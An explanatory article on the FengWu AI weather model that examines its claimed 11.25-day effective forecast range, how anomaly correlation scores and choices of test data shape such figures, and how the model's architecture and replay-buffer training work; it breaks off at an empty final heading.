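# FengWu and the claim of skilful weather forecasts to 11.25 days

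## What was announced, and what FengWu is

FengWu is a machine-learning model that forecasts global weather up to two weeks ahead. Shanghai AI Laboratory launched it with several partners in April 2023, and the Hong Kong Observatory and the China Meteorological Administration (CMA) have since adopted it. In February 2026 The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, put the model's forecasts at 11.25 days in a headline and called it the world's first to exceed 10 days.

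The figure of 11.25 days is FengWu's effective forecast range. Lead time is the time between a forecast's starting moment and the moment it predicts, and the effective range is the longest lead time at which the correlation between forecasts and the real weather still passes 0.6, a conventional threshold. The range is an average over many forecasts, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of rain in one city eleven days ahead.

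Even so, 11.25 days would be a large advance. According to *精准预报全球 日天气* (郜, 2023), a launch report in Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News, the best physics-based model at the time managed 8.5 days, and global forecasts had been gaining about one day of useful range per decade. At that pace, the extra 2.75 days would take more than 25 years. Meteorologists interviewed in *“风乌”气象大模型科学家团队:用AI预报极端天气未来不是梦!* (赵, 2023), a Global Times article, considered anything past day 10 too uncertain to count as an effective forecast, although many apps show the weather for the next 15 days.

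The headline left out the weather variable, the year of the test, the data used to represent the real weather, and the version of FengWu. The variable alone can change the range of skilful forecasts by days. Bai and Zhang's *Fengwu*, a 2024 slide presentation from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists 10.75 days for Z500 and 14 days for air temperature two metres above the ground, both for the original model. Z500 is in effect the height of the surface where air pressure equals 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, and maps of it show the large-scale pattern of highs and lows that steers the weather below. Forecasters usually judge a global model on Z500, so the 11.25 days probably refer to it too. The year matters because the atmosphere is easier to predict in some years than in others.

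### How global forecasts work

Medium-range forecasts cover up to about two weeks ahead. Forecasting that far ahead requires a model of the whole globe, because a disturbance over the western Pacific, for example, can reach North America within a week. Weather services also use the global forecast to supply the background and boundary conditions for finer regional models.

The established method is numerical weather prediction, which solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a computer. In *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Models in Weather Forecasting*, written for the Hong Kong Observatory's readers, Lai (2025) explains that the model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid, takes in observations from ground stations, satellites and radars, and calculates how wind, temperature, pressure and humidity change over time at each grid point. In their review, *Improving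 Global Weather and Ocean Wave Forecast with Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, Ling, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) put the limit of reliable prediction by this method at roughly nine days, which they attribute to errors in the starting data, the complexity of the physics and the amount of computing required.

FengWu learned from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and it does not solve physical equations. Given the current state, it predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast. Bai and Zhang put the running time at 30 seconds on a single graphics processor.

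Both FengWu and its tests depend on data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose forecasts are the usual standard of comparison. AI developers most often try to beat IFS-HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast, which has run on a grid of about 9 km since 2016. ECMWF also produces ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, known as a reanalysis, on a coarser grid of about 25 km. ECMWF makes it by running one fixed version of its forecasting system over decades of old observations, so that the data for a day in 1983 and a day in 2017 have the same form. Most AI weather models, including FengWu, are trained on ERA5.

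Forecasters cannot wait for a reanalysis such as ERA5, so they start a real-time forecast from the operational analysis, a weather centre's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF computes its operational analysis every six hours from the newest observations and its own previous forecast. ERA5 and the operational analysis differ a little everywhere, and a developer can test a model on either. *FengWu-GHR* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the 9 km version of FengWu, uses the operational analysis for scoring because it is fairer to IFS-HRES. IFS-HRES starts from the operational analysis, so it already shows an error at hour zero when scored against ERA5. The operational analysis is also the more practical choice, because a live forecast cannot start from ERA5.

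Most tests of AI weather models are hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates made using only data from before those dates. Han and colleagues, for instance, trained their model on data up to the end of 2021 and ran it through 2022. The cut-off keeps the test period out of the training data, but developers can still look at the scores and adjust the design before they publish, so a season of real-time use is better evidence than a season of hindcasts.

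FengWu's range also describes a single forecast from a single starting state. Weather centres also run ensembles, which are sets of dozens of forecasts from slightly different starting states. The spread among the forecasts shows how uncertain the outlook is. Ling and colleagues cite an ECMWF ensemble of 51 forecasts on an 18 km grid, which occupied 1,530 supercomputer nodes for 82 minutes. The average of the forecasts, called the ensemble mean, is smoother than any one of them because features on which they disagree cancel out. At long lead times, a smooth map tends to correlate better with the eventual weather than a sharp map with its storms in the wrong places. A range for an ensemble mean therefore isn't directly comparable with FengWu's, even when the numbers are similar. Another reporter of the same surname, 赵 (2026), in *“风清”AI全球短中期集合天气预报系统，过审！*, gives 11.0 days for the ensemble mean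 of Z500 from Fengqing, a new AI ensemble system at CMA, based on data from January 2025 to August 2026.

### Who built it

Shanghai AI Laboratory presented FengWu on 7 April 2023. 郜 lists five partners: the University of Science and Technology of China, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, the Institute of Atmospheric Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Shanghai Central Meteorological Observatory. The Global Times printed the same list that July. Neither newspaper reported what each partner did, though 郜 credits the method to the laboratory's "AI for Earth" joint team. The name comes from the *xiangfeng tongwu*, a bronze crow used as a wind gauge in the Qin and Han dynasties.

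The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) is on neither list, but it has presented FengWu as substantially its own. A January 2025 article in its magazine described the system as the work of the university and "other organisations including the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory". The visible link between CUHK and FengWu is Ouyang Wanli. The Global Times in 2023 and 新民晚报's *预测“东边日出西边雨”不再难* (2024), on the launch of the 9 km version, described him as a leading scientist at the Shanghai laboratory. CUHK's magazine described him as a professor in the university's Department of Information Engineering. He may have held both posts at once or moved between them, as researchers often do.

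In the magazine, Ouyang said that Shanghai AI Laboratory provided researchers and the graphics processors for the calculations, and that development took just under a year. The hardest part, he said, was downloading the enormous quantity of data from ECMWF and finding methods that could handle it. The magazine describes no specific contribution from CUHK beyond Ouyang's part in the work. On this evidence, the laboratory is the main developer, and outside reporters tend to treat it as such. AsiaOne's *China bets on AI weather forecasting as extreme weather intensifies* (2026), for example, credits FengWu to the laboratory alone.

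The paper on FengWu-GHR, the 9 km version, gives a more exact record of who was involved. Six of its ten authors (Han and colleagues), including Ouyang, give Shanghai AI Laboratory as an affiliation, and Bai Lei of the laboratory led the project. The others come from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (not the Hong Kong university mentioned earlier), Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, and two CMA centres, the National Meteorological Information Center and the National Meteorological Center.

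"FengWu" refers to several models, and a forecast range for one may not hold for another. The version that Ling and colleagues describe in their review works on a 25 km grid, forecasts 189 quantities at 37 levels of the atmosphere and at the surface, and has 751 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that are set during training. The developers have also publicly released a smaller version. According to *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026), this version has 13 levels and 69 variables and was trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, while the version in operational use was trained further on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2017 to 2021. Researchers who test the public version are therefore not testing the one that a weather service runs. Another model, FengWu-GHR, has more than 4 billion parameters.

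### From 10.75 days to 11.25

Since 2023, FengWu's developers and their institutions have published increasingly long forecast ranges. The table lists these alongside HK PEI Lab's web page *Earth Observation and Weather Prediction*, which was online by December 2024.

| When | Claimed range | Model | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 10.75 days | FengWu | 郜 |
| Early 2024 | up to 11 days | FengWu-GHR | Ling and colleagues |
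| By December 2024 | 11.25 days | FengWu-GHR | HK PEI Lab |
| January 2025 | 11 and 11.25 days | FengWu and FengWu-GHR, together | CUHK |
| February 2026 | 11.25 days | FengWu, version not given | The Standard |

The figure in the February 2026 headline was at least a year old, since CUHK had published it in January 2025. The developers may have run a new test since then and got the same number, but nothing in the headline indicates that they did. Xinhua's *China's AI system advances global medium-range weather forecasts* (April 2023) had already credited FengWu with pushing forecasts past ten days. Whether FengWu was the first to do so also depends on how other systems performed.

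FengWu produces a map every six hours, so its range can only grow in quarter-day steps. The claimed ranges of 10.75, 11 and 11.25 days correspond to the 43rd, 44th and 45th maps. The 2026 headline is therefore only two maps, or twelve hours, beyond the launch claim. Differences in the test year or the reference data could plausibly produce a gap of that size without any change in the model.

Reports stated the reference data only for the earliest figure, 10.75 days. In 2023, 郜 and Xinhua both specified that this figure was based on reanalysis data, which a forecaster does not have in real time. CUHK's article and The Standard's headline omit this qualification. Ling and colleagues add that FengWu kept its lead when it started from the same operational analysis as IFS-HRES, but they don't give a number of days for that test.

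CUHK's article is the weakest source in the series, though it is also the developers' fullest statement of the 11.25-day figure. It puts effective forecasts "beyond 11.25 days" in one sentence and "up to 11 and 11.25 days" in the next, without assigning either number to a model. It says FengWu learned from more than half a century of data, whereas Han and colleagues give 1979 to 2021 for the 9 km version. It also says the 9 km grid makes the system over seven times more accurate. The area of a grid cell shrank by that factor, from about 625 square kilometres to 81, which shows more local detail but does not make a forecast seven times better.

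The magazine's figures are most likely 11 days for the original FengWu and 11.25 for FengWu-GHR, which agrees with HK PEI Lab's page. Ling and colleagues' review instead gives 10.75 days for the original and 11 for FengWu-GHR. Bai Lei, who leads the FengWu-GHR project, co-wrote that review, so the discrepancy is within the developers' own circle. A later retest or a different variable could explain it. The FengWu-GHR paper does not show which figures are right because its comparison with IFS-HRES stops at day 10.

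## How a forecast range in days is calculated

Developers find a model's effective range by running it from several hundred past dates and scoring each forecast map against the weather that followed, using the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC). They then average the scores at each lead time. The range is the last lead time at which the average is still above 0.6.

### The anomaly correlation coefficient

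An anomaly is a departure from climatology, the long-term average for a place and date. If the 500 hPa surface is normally at 5,500 m over a town in early March and is at 5,580 m today, the anomaly is +80 m.

Even a useless forecast of raw heights would correlate well with the real map, because the surface is always high over the tropics and low near the poles, and it rises every summer. ECMWF (2015) gives these seasonal changes in its user guide as the reason for subtracting the climate average before calculating the correlation.

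Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherBench 2*, a standard set of tests for global weather models, define the score of one map as

$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f_i\,o_i}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i w_i\,f_i^2\right)\left(\sum_i w_i\,o_i^2\right)}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast anomaly at grid point $i$, $o_i$ is the observed anomaly, and $w_i$ is a weight for the point's area. The numerator adds up the products of the two anomalies. A product is positive where the forecast and the weather depart from normal in the same direction, and negative where they depart in opposite directions. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the anomalies' overall size, so the score always lies between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. The "observed" values come from ERA5 or an operational analysis.

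The weights correct for the uneven spacing of the grid points. Every circle of latitude has the same number of points, but the circles shrink towards the poles, so an unweighted sum would count the polar regions far too heavily. Han and colleagues weight each point by the cosine of its latitude, which gives a point at 60° half the weight of one on the equator.

Take four places with equal weights:

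| Place | Observed anomaly (m) | Forecast anomaly (m) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 4,800 |
| B | −40 | 30 | −1,200 |
| C | 20 | −20 | −400 |
| D | −60 | −50 | 3,000 |

The products add up to 6,200. The squared observed anomalies add up to 12,000 and the squared forecast anomalies to 7,400, so the ACC is 6,200/√(12,000 × 7,400), or about 0.66. The forecast passes the 0.6 threshold even though it has the wrong sign at two of the four places, because it is right where the anomalies are largest.

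### From scores to days

FengWu forecasts in six-hour steps, and 11.25 days is the 45th step (45 × 6 = 270 hours). If the average ACC is above 0.6 at that step and below it at the next, the developers report 11.25 days, though the curve crosses the threshold between 11.25 and 11.5 days. Other AI models with six-hour steps also have ranges in quarter days. *FuXi* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), the paper on a Fudan University model, reports 10.5 days for that model's Z500 and 9.25 for IFS-HRES, from forecasts started twice a day through 2018.

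A small change in ACC can move the range by one or two six-hour steps. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe and colleagues, 2013) gives a typical ACC of 0.83 for ECMWF's day-6 forecasts of Z500 in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. Forecasts of that period fell to 0.6 a little after day 8, so their ACC dropped by roughly 0.025 per step. At that rate, the half day between FengWu's claims of 10.75 and 11.25 days corresponds to about 0.05 of ACC. The real difference is probably smaller, since a curve that takes longer to reach 0.6 usually falls more slowly.

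### What a score of 0.6 means in error

The ACC measures how well patterns match, and forecasters also want to know how many metres or degrees a forecast is off. For that they use the root mean square error (RMSE): square the error at every point, average the squares, and take the square root. The two scores are closely linked. The error at a point is $f-o$, whose square is $f^2+o^2-2fo$. Averaging over the map gives

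$$\mathrm{MSE}=\sigma_f^2+\sigma_o^2-2\,\sigma_f\,\sigma_o\,\mathrm{ACC}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $\sigma_f$ is the typical size of the forecast anomalies and $\sigma_o$ that of the observed ones. If neither set has an overall bias, these sizes are standard deviations. Meteorologists call $\sigma_f$ the forecast activity. In the four-place example the formula gives 1,850 + 3,000 − 3,100 = 1,750, an RMSE of about 42 m.

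The natural rival is a "forecast" of climatology, which predicts normal weather everywhere. Its anomalies are all zero, so its mean squared error is simply $\sigma_o^2$. Now suppose that a model's weather is as lively as the real weather, so that $\sigma_f=\sigma_o$. Its squared error is then $2(1-\mathrm{ACC})$ times that of climatology:

| ACC | Squared error relative to climatology | RMSE relative to climatology |
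|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 200% | 141% |

The range ends when the anomaly correlation falls to 0.6. At that point, the forecast's squared error is only a fifth lower than that of climatology, the average weather for the date. At 0.5, the forecast is no more accurate than climatology.

Real forecasts follow the formula closely. In the day-6 forecasts that Thorpe and colleagues examined, the activity was about 94 m and the RMSE was 53 m. The formula gives an ACC of 0.84 for these values, and they report 0.83. With the same activity, a forecast at the 0.6 threshold would have an RMSE of 84 m, compared with 94 m for climatology. So on the last day of its effective range, a model with realistic activity is only slightly better than climatology.

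### Where the threshold came from

Early researchers put the limit of predictability at the point where two forecasts from almost identical starting conditions differ as much as two weather maps picked at random. Bengtsson (1981) points out in *Numerical prediction of atmospheric blocking* that this limit has little practical meaning, because by then the error is √2 times that of climatology. He adopted a stricter limit that Döös had suggested in 1970, under which a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches the climatological level. Hollingsworth and colleagues applied this rule in 1979 to a series of ten-day test forecasts at ECMWF. The results agreed quite well with an independent, subjective judgement of the same forecasts, and the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) was around 0.6 when the error reached the climatological level.

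The formula gives 0.5 rather than 0.6, and bias may explain the difference. Bengtsson wrote that every numerical model he knew of produced systematic errors. These add to the squared error, so a biased forecast can be no better than climatology while its pattern still correlates at 0.6. Forecast anomalies 20% too large would have the same effect. Today's models have smaller biases, but 0.6 remains a convention that roughly matches forecasters' experience. ECMWF has tracked its forecasts against this level since the 1980s, and its current guide for forecasters says the positions of large weather systems have no forecasting value below 0.6. *Learning to Advect* (2026), a paper on a new AI model, still gives 0.6 as the usual mark of a useful forecast. A forecast that scores 0.59 is about as good as one that scores 0.61.

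### How smoothing changes the score

A developer can lower a model's RMSE without improving the weather pattern it predicts, by shrinking the forecast anomalies. For a given ACC, the formula gives the smallest error when $\sigma_f=\mathrm{ACC}\times\sigma_o$. At an ACC of 0.6, cutting the anomalies to 60% of their natural size lowers the squared error from 80% of climatology's to 64%. The highs and lows on the resulting map are weaker but stay in the same places.

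Shrinking every forecast anomaly by the same factor leaves the ACC unchanged. Halving the forecasts in the four-place example, to 30, 15, −10 and −25, halves both the top and bottom of the fraction, so the score is still 0.66. In *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, Bonavita and Geer (2025) explain this by treating the forecast and observed anomalies as two arrows in a space with one dimension per grid point. The ACC is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so shortening one of them doesn't change the score.

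Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, separated the ACC from the biases that also affect skill against climatology. The ACC therefore measures potential skill, the skill a forecast could have if its biases and amplitude were corrected.

Smoothing is different, because it removes some features and keeps others. Large weather patterns stay predictable for longer than small ones, so late in a forecast the small features are mostly noise, and removing them raises the ACC. Suppose large patterns make up 80% of the variance in both the forecast and the real weather and still correlate at 0.7, while the small features no longer correlate. The ACC of the full map is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold. Removing the small features from the forecast leaves the average of the products on the top line at 0.56, but reduces the forecast's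 activity to √0.8, or 0.89, of its former level. The ACC rises to 0.56/0.89 = 0.63, above the threshold, even though the forecast of the large patterns hasn't changed.

Averaging an ensemble raises the score in the same way. In an ideal large ensemble, where the real weather behaves like one more member, the ACC of the mean is the square root of a single member's ACC, so if a single member scores 0.36, the mean scores 0.6. In the year to June 2024, the mean of ECMWF's ensemble scored as well for Z500 on day 9 as an individual member did on day 7.

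Bonavita and Geer separate useful signal from noise with a measure called forecast information, the ACC multiplied by the ratio of forecast activity to observed activity. In the smoothing example, it is 0.56 both before and after smoothing. They cite a 2024 study by Feng and colleagues, which found that ensemble means got their higher ACC mainly by reducing noise and held slightly less information than a single forecast.

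AI models tend to produce smooth forecasts even without an ensemble. Developers usually train them to minimise average error, and when several outcomes are possible, the average of them all has the smallest expected squared error. Rasp and colleagues found this blurring in several AI models and noted that blurry forecasts score well on both RMSE and ACC. Han and colleagues likewise found that activity fell in most of FengWu-GHR's variables as lead time increased.

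A smooth forecast can still be the better choice for someone who needs a single best guess of next week's large-scale pattern, because it leaves out the noise. ECMWF recommends the ensemble mean to forecasters for this reason. But the smooth map isn't a state the atmosphere could be in, and two models with equal ranges may differ considerably in how much weather their maps contain. A comparison of ranges should therefore include the activity as well.

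### Choices that move the result

A forecast range in days depends on the variable, region, season and year, the reference data, and the years used to calculate the climatology. It also depends on whether the forecast is a single run or an ensemble mean.

Two-metre temperature usually gives longer ranges than Z500. Chen and colleagues report 14.5 days for it, four more than for Z500, and FengWu's figures show a similar gap. This may be partly because temperature anomalies over the oceans change slowly. Climate warming may also contribute. Rasp and colleagues caution that a 30-year climatology contains some drift, especially for temperature. If a test year is warmer than the climatology almost everywhere, forecast and observed anomalies are both mostly positive, so they correlate even if the model has no skill at day-to-day weather. ECMWF largely avoids this problem in its routine scores by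 first subtracting the region's average anomaly, but the formula that most AI developers use, including FengWu-GHR's, omits this step.

A model's forecast range can depend as much on the month tested as on the model itself. According to ECMWF's *Landmark in forecast performance* (2010), the ACC of its forecasts at that time fell to 0.6 around day 8 on average. In February 2010 it was still 0.67 on day 10 for the northern hemisphere and 0.61 for Europe. The atmosphere was in an unusual and persistent state that winter, with high pressure over the Arctic, and large persistent anomalies raise the ACC. Thorpe and colleagues confirmed the effect with forecasts from a system that ECMWF had kept unchanged for years, whose scores also rose from mid-2009 to mid-2011. Langland and Maue (2012), in *Recent Northern Hemisphere mid-latitude medium-range deterministic forecast skill*, found that the ACC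 rose and fell together in three forecasting systems. Two models tested on different years, such as 2018 and 2022, may therefore differ in range simply because of the weather in those years.

ERA5 is used to start forecasts as well as to score them, and starting from it gives forecasts an advantage because it includes later observations. For a forecast that starts at midnight UTC, the ERA5 starting state uses observations from up to nine hours after midnight, compared with three hours for the operational analysis. Rasp and colleagues cite a test of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, in which forecasts that used the later observations had errors up to 5% smaller. Overall, though, they found very similar scores for AI models started from ERA5 and from operational analyses.

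The years behind the climatology receive less attention, and they could matter more. Chen and colleagues used 24 years of ERA5, 1993 to 2016, as did the developers of GraphCast in *GraphCast* (2022). Han and colleagues had only six years of 9 km analyses, 2016 to 2021, and averaged them by day of the year. An average over six years still contains some of the chance weather of those years. Subtracting it puts the same random error into the forecast anomaly and the observed one, and that shared error makes them look more alike. For a model with realistic activity and a climatology averaged from $n$ independent years, the measured score is approximately

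$$\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\mathrm{ACC}+1/n}{1+1/n}$$

A forecast with a true ACC of 0.60 would score 0.62 against a 24-year climatology and 0.66 against a six-year one. At the rate of decline estimated above, that difference of 0.04 would add one or two six-hour steps to the range. If FengWu's developers scored the 11.25-day range against six years and the 10.75-day range against a longer record, the change of climatology alone could account for much of the gain.

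Averaging over neighbouring dates removes most of this noise. Rasp and colleagues smooth a 30-year climatology with a 61-day window, and *One2N* (2026), a recent paper on high-resolution AI forecasts, describes a window of 30 days on either side for a climatology of only five years. The noise also matters less when two models are compared on the same test, because it raises both scores. FengWu's lead over IFS-HRES on the same test is therefore better evidence than the number of days.

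### Rain, storms and single cities

Z500 alone does not determine where it rains, and the ACC is a poor way to score rain forecasts. Most places are dry most of the time and a few are very wet, so a forecast of drizzle over a wide area can score higher than one that puts a sharp band of rain in slightly the wrong place.

ECMWF and the World Meteorological Organization use a score called SEEPS, which classes each rainfall forecast as dry, light rain or heavy rain and penalises vague forecasts. When Rasp and colleagues applied it to forecasts for 2020, IFS-HRES scored best and the smoother forecasts did worse. The order was reversed when the forecasts were scored by root-mean-square error.

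A forecast map can have a high ACC and still get a storm badly wrong, because storms cover little of the globe. For Hurricane Laura in August 2020, Rasp and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted the track fairly well but missed the strength of the winds and the depth of the low pressure. These forecasts were made within five days of landfall, well inside both models' effective range.

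Individual forecasts also vary widely around the average. Among seven test forecasts from February 1976 that Bengtsson describes, the shortest was useful for less than five days and the longest for more than eight. Modern forecasts stay useful for longer, but some still fail early. Rasp and colleagues found several dates in 2020 on which six-day forecasts for Europe were far worse than usual, sometimes for both physical and AI models. A model can therefore have an effective range of 11.25 days even if many of its forecasts fall below the 0.6 threshold days earlier.

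The number is even less informative for a single city. FengWu-GHR's grid has about eight million points, and a city covers only a few of them. On a day when the global map scores 0.66, the forecast can easily have the wrong sign at those points, as it does at places B and C in the example above.

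## How FengWu makes a forecast

FengWu forecasts the weather 11.25 days ahead by running one neural network 45 times in a row. Each run advances the forecast by six hours, and its output becomes part of the input to the next run. In the released version, only the first two runs use any real data. Later runs use only the network's own forecasts, so the developers' main problem was keeping small errors from growing over dozens of runs.

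The details of the original design here come from later descriptions: the developers' slides, follow-up papers and released code, and a reconstruction by the chip maker NVIDIA.

### From the starting state to day 11.25

FengWu represents the atmosphere with five quantities at each pressure level: geopotential (in effect the height of the pressure surface), temperature, specific humidity (the share of water vapour in the air), and the west–east and south–north components of the wind. It uses four more near the surface: the same two wind components at 10 metres, the temperature at two metres, and the air pressure at sea level. This gives 5 × 37 + 4 = 189 values at each grid point with 37 pressure levels, or 69 with 13 levels.

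The grid has a point every 0.25°, in 721 rows from pole to pole and 1,440 columns around the globe, or about 1.04 million points. One complete state of the atmosphere is 196 million numbers in the 37-level version and 72 million in the 13-level one. It does not include rain, clouds, soil moisture or sea temperature. A forecaster has to get rainfall from another model or estimate it from FengWu's winds and humidity.

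The instructions that Bai and Zhang's laboratory published with the code use 1 January 2018 as their example. The released model needs two states, six hours apart, so that the input shows which way the weather is moving. Carried on to the 45th run, the example looks like this:

| Run | Input states | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06:00 and 12:00 on 1 January, both real | 18:00 on 1 January |
| 2 | 12:00 (real) and 18:00 (forecast) on 1 January | 00:00 on 2 January |
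| 3 | 18:00 on 1 January and 00:00 on 2 January, both forecast | 06:00 on 2 January |
| 45 | 06:00 and 12:00 on 12 January, both forecast | 18:00 on 12 January |

In symbols, if $\hat{x}_k$ is the state after $k$ runs and $f_\theta$ is the network with its trained parameters $\theta$, then

$$\hat{x}_{k+1}=f_\theta(\hat{x}_{k-1},\hat{x}_k)$$

Every run uses the same parameters. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of procedure autoregressive and the whole chain of runs a roll-out.

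PaddleScience, a library of scientific models for Baidu's PaddlePaddle software, has published code that shows each run in detail. The program first puts all the variables on a common scale by subtracting a fixed mean from each variable and dividing by a fixed standard deviation, so that a pressure of 101,300 pascals and a wind of 5 metres a second become numbers of similar size. It then joins the two states, runs the network, and replaces the older state with the new forecast. It also converts each forecast back to ordinary units and saves it. The loop runs 56 times, which takes the forecast to day 14. Nothing in the program changes at day 11.25, so the model keeps producing complete weather maps after its effective range has ended, and they look no less definite than the earlier ones.

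The input contains no date and no map of mountains and coasts. The network has to pick up the season and the time of day from the atmosphere, and the terrain from its steady effect on the weather at each grid point.

### Separate encoders, joined by a transformer

The height of the 500 hPa surface changes gently over thousands of kilometres, while humidity can change sharply across a single front. FengWu gives each kind of variable its own encoder, a part of the network that condenses a map into a shorter list of features. In their review, Ling and colleagues describe each variable as an independent "modality", or type of data, and count this design among the reasons for FengWu's success. Pangu-Weather, by contrast, treats all its variables as one modality.

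NVIDIA's *Source code for physicsnemo.models.fengwu.fengwu*, written to follow the original FengWu paper, gives the most detailed layout of the model. In this version, the model has six encoders, one for the four surface variables together and one for each of the five upper-air variables at all levels. Each encoder divides the globe into patches of 4 × 4 grid points and describes each patch with 192 numbers. It then merges neighbouring patches into larger ones of 8 × 8 grid points, or 2° by 2°. This leaves 91 × 180 = 16,380 patches per encoder, or 98,280 in total.

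A transformer then combines them. It updates each item with information from the others, using the items' contents to calculate how much weight to give each one. This operation, called attention, lets the features for wind draw on those for temperature and pressure nearby, which matters because the variables depend on each other. Away from the equator, for instance, high-altitude wind blows roughly along the height contours of a pressure surface, so a forecast that moves a trough of low pressure without turning the wind would be physically wrong. FengWu has no equation that enforces this relation, so the transformer has to learn it from examples.

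Comparing every item with every other would mean almost 10 billion pairs in each layer. NVIDIA's version limits attention to windows of 144 items, which cuts the number of pairs by a factor of nearly 700. Each window spans two groups of variables and an area of about 12° of latitude by 24° of longitude.

Six decoders, one for each kind of variable, turn the combined features back into maps. Each decoder also receives finer features directly from the matching encoder, which helps it restore detail lost when the patches merged.

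NVIDIA's code takes one starting state instead of the released model's two, and it uses relative humidity instead of the specific humidity listed in the developers' instructions. The code is a good guide to FengWu's general layout, but testing it would not measure the performance of FengWu itself.

### A loss that allows for uncertainty

Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how far its forecasts are from the real weather. FengWu predicts 189 variables, so its developers had to decide how much each should count towards the loss. If they added up the squared errors with equal weight, the variables that are hardest to predict would dominate the total, and improving the others would do little to reduce it.

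Bai and Zhang list a "multi-task loss" among FengWu's three main design choices, and the review by Ling and colleagues adds that FengWu treats forecasting as a probabilistic task. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FengWu-W2S*, a paper on a version that forecasts up to 42 days ahead, call it a "probability loss" and refer to the original FengWu paper for the definition. These descriptions fit a standard technique in which the network predicts both a value $\mu$ and its own uncertainty $\sigma$. If the errors follow a bell curve, the usual loss for a true value $x$ is

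$$L=\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma$$

This is the textbook form, and FengWu's may differ in detail. The first term divides the squared error by the uncertainty, so an error of a given size adds less to the loss where the network predicts high uncertainty. The second term grows with the predicted uncertainty, which keeps the network from lowering its loss by predicting a huge uncertainty everywhere. On average, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ matches the typical size of the error.

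Suppose the typical error is 1.0 for one variable and 0.2 for another, on the common scale. Under a plain squared error they contribute 1.0 and 0.04, so a 10% improvement in the first variable reduces the loss 25 times as much as a 10% improvement in the second. Once each $\sigma$ matches its variable's error, the first term equals 0.5 for both, and a 10% improvement in either reduces the loss by the same amount. The network learns the weights during training, so nobody has to set all 189 by hand.

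FengWu is trained with a probabilistic loss, but it is not an ensemble. For any given $\sigma$, the best choice of $\mu$ is still the average of the possible outcomes, so the loss favours smooth forecasts, as an ordinary squared error does. Forecasters don't seem to receive the uncertainties either. PaddleScience's code keeps only the first 69 channels of the network's output, so it would discard the values of $\sigma$ if the released model still produces them.

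### The replay buffer

A network trained only on real weather has a weakness in long forecasts, because from the third run onwards its inputs are its own predictions, with slightly blurred fronts and misplaced storms. It wasn't trained on such inputs, so it may add further errors, which make the next input even less realistic.

FengWu's developers dealt with this by storing forecasts during training and using them again as inputs. Bai and Zhang's diagram of this "replay buffer" shows a cycle:

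1. The network starts from a real state $x_i$ and forecasts the next one, $\hat{x}_{i+1}$. Training compares the forecast with the real $x_{i+1}$ and adjusts the parameters.
2. The program writes $\hat{x}_{i+1}$ to the buffer.
3. Later, it reads $\hat{x}_{i+1}$ back and gives it to the network as an input. The network forecasts $\hat{x}_{i+2}$, and training compares this with the real $x_{i+2}$.
4. The program writes $\hat{x}_{i+2}$ to the buffer too, and the cycle continues.

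After a while the buffer holds forecasts for many lead times. The network trains on these flawed forecasts as well as on real data, and because the target is always the real weather, it learns to correct some of the flaws instead of carrying them forward.

A small change in how errors carry over from one run to the next can make a large difference by day 11. Suppose that each run multiplies the existing error by 1.10 and adds one unit of new error. After 45 runs, the total is about 720 units. If training lowers the multiplier to 1.05, the total is about 160. Real forecast errors level off once the forecast is no better than an unrelated weather map, but the example shows why developers care so much about how errors carry over.

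The replay buffer also saves memory. Training more directly for long lead times means running the network many times in a row and adjusting the parameters for the whole chain at once, which requires the computer to keep the intermediate results of every run. With the buffer, each training example is a single run, no matter how far into a forecast its input comes from. Han and colleagues therefore describe the buffer as an implicit way of training for long lead times.

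How much the buffer helps is unclear. Ling and colleagues say in their review that it limits the build-up of errors, but they report no test of FengWu with and without it. Bai and Zhang's diagram gives the longest lead time in the buffer only as $l$, so it doesn't show whether training reached the 45th run.

The buffer may also make forecasts smoother. A stored forecast for day 8 will often have a storm in the wrong place. The network cannot determine where the storm should be, so the safest way to reduce its expected error is to weaken the storm. As the previous section explained, this smoothing can raise the anomaly correlation, so it could account for some of FengWu's range.

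Two later studies show that errors still build up. Ling, Chen and colleagues ran FengWu for 360 steps, or three months, and compared it with FengWu-W2S, which adds sea temperature, soil moisture and other ocean and land data. Between days 10 and 42, FengWu-W2S's errors grew more slowly than FengWu's and levelled off sooner. Both the additional data and small random changes to the starting state and the network helped. An atmosphere-only model may therefore be missing useful information by day 11, though the test does not show how much that information would improve the forecast at that point.

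The other study, *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, compared ten-day forecasts from FengWu, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. FengWu had the smallest errors in temperature and wind throughout, but by day 10 it had become the worst of the three at reproducing how the winter circulation around the Arctic changes after particular weather patterns. The researchers point out that training reinforces any relationship that improves the forecasts, whether it is a physical mechanism or a statistical shortcut.

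### The research version and the deployed one

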